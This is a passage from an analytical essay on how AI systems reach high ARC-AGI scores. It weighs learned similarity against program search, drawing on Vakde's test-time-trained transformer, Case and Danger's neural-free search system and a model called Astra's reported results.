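Learned similarity here only has to suggest operations, and checking against the examples catches most of its mistakes. The whole puzzle may be unlike anything in training even when every step is familiar. So the argument's second step, about rules that never occurred, applies much more weakly to rules made of parts that did occur. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, says that every concept needed for the first ARC test's evaluation puzzles already occurs in its training puzzles. The search takes longer in less familiar cases but need not fail, so which puzzles can be solved depends partly on how much computation is available, at least until a puzzle needs an operation that is missing from the stock.

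Search can also work without any learned similarity. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a system with no neural network that searches for short programs fitting the examples, guided by pattern-matchers that encode basic knowledge about shapes and objects. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, more than four times o3's best score on ARC Prize's own set. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Someone who explains a high ARC score by search alone would have to account for the gap between 13% and the scores above 90% in late 2026.

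Vakde's system changes the similarity measure at answer time. He trains a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles' examples, including those of the puzzles it will be tested on, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Although the measure is adjusted after the puzzle appears, the similarity account isn't trivial, because the adjustment uses only the examples and the system can still get the hidden answer wrong. For such a system, "near the training distribution" has to include the puzzle's own examples, so every puzzle is near to some extent.

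It is unclear how much Astra depends on search. When ARC Prize let it run its own code in a separate setup, it wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games, and the foundation treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The provider-adapter scores came without that setup, and Astra still reached 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". It still played over many turns and could learn from the outcome of each action, so this score doesn't measure pretraining alone. Astra took too few actions to have solved the games by blind trial and error, but it could have searched internally between actions, because the score doesn't count those steps.

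If search turns out to explain most of the result, Chollet's statement about pretraining could still be true, but it would apply to only one component. To deflate the whole system's competence, a critic would have to name a limit on what that component and search can do together, and the ARC tasks released so far no longer show such a limit for the leading models.
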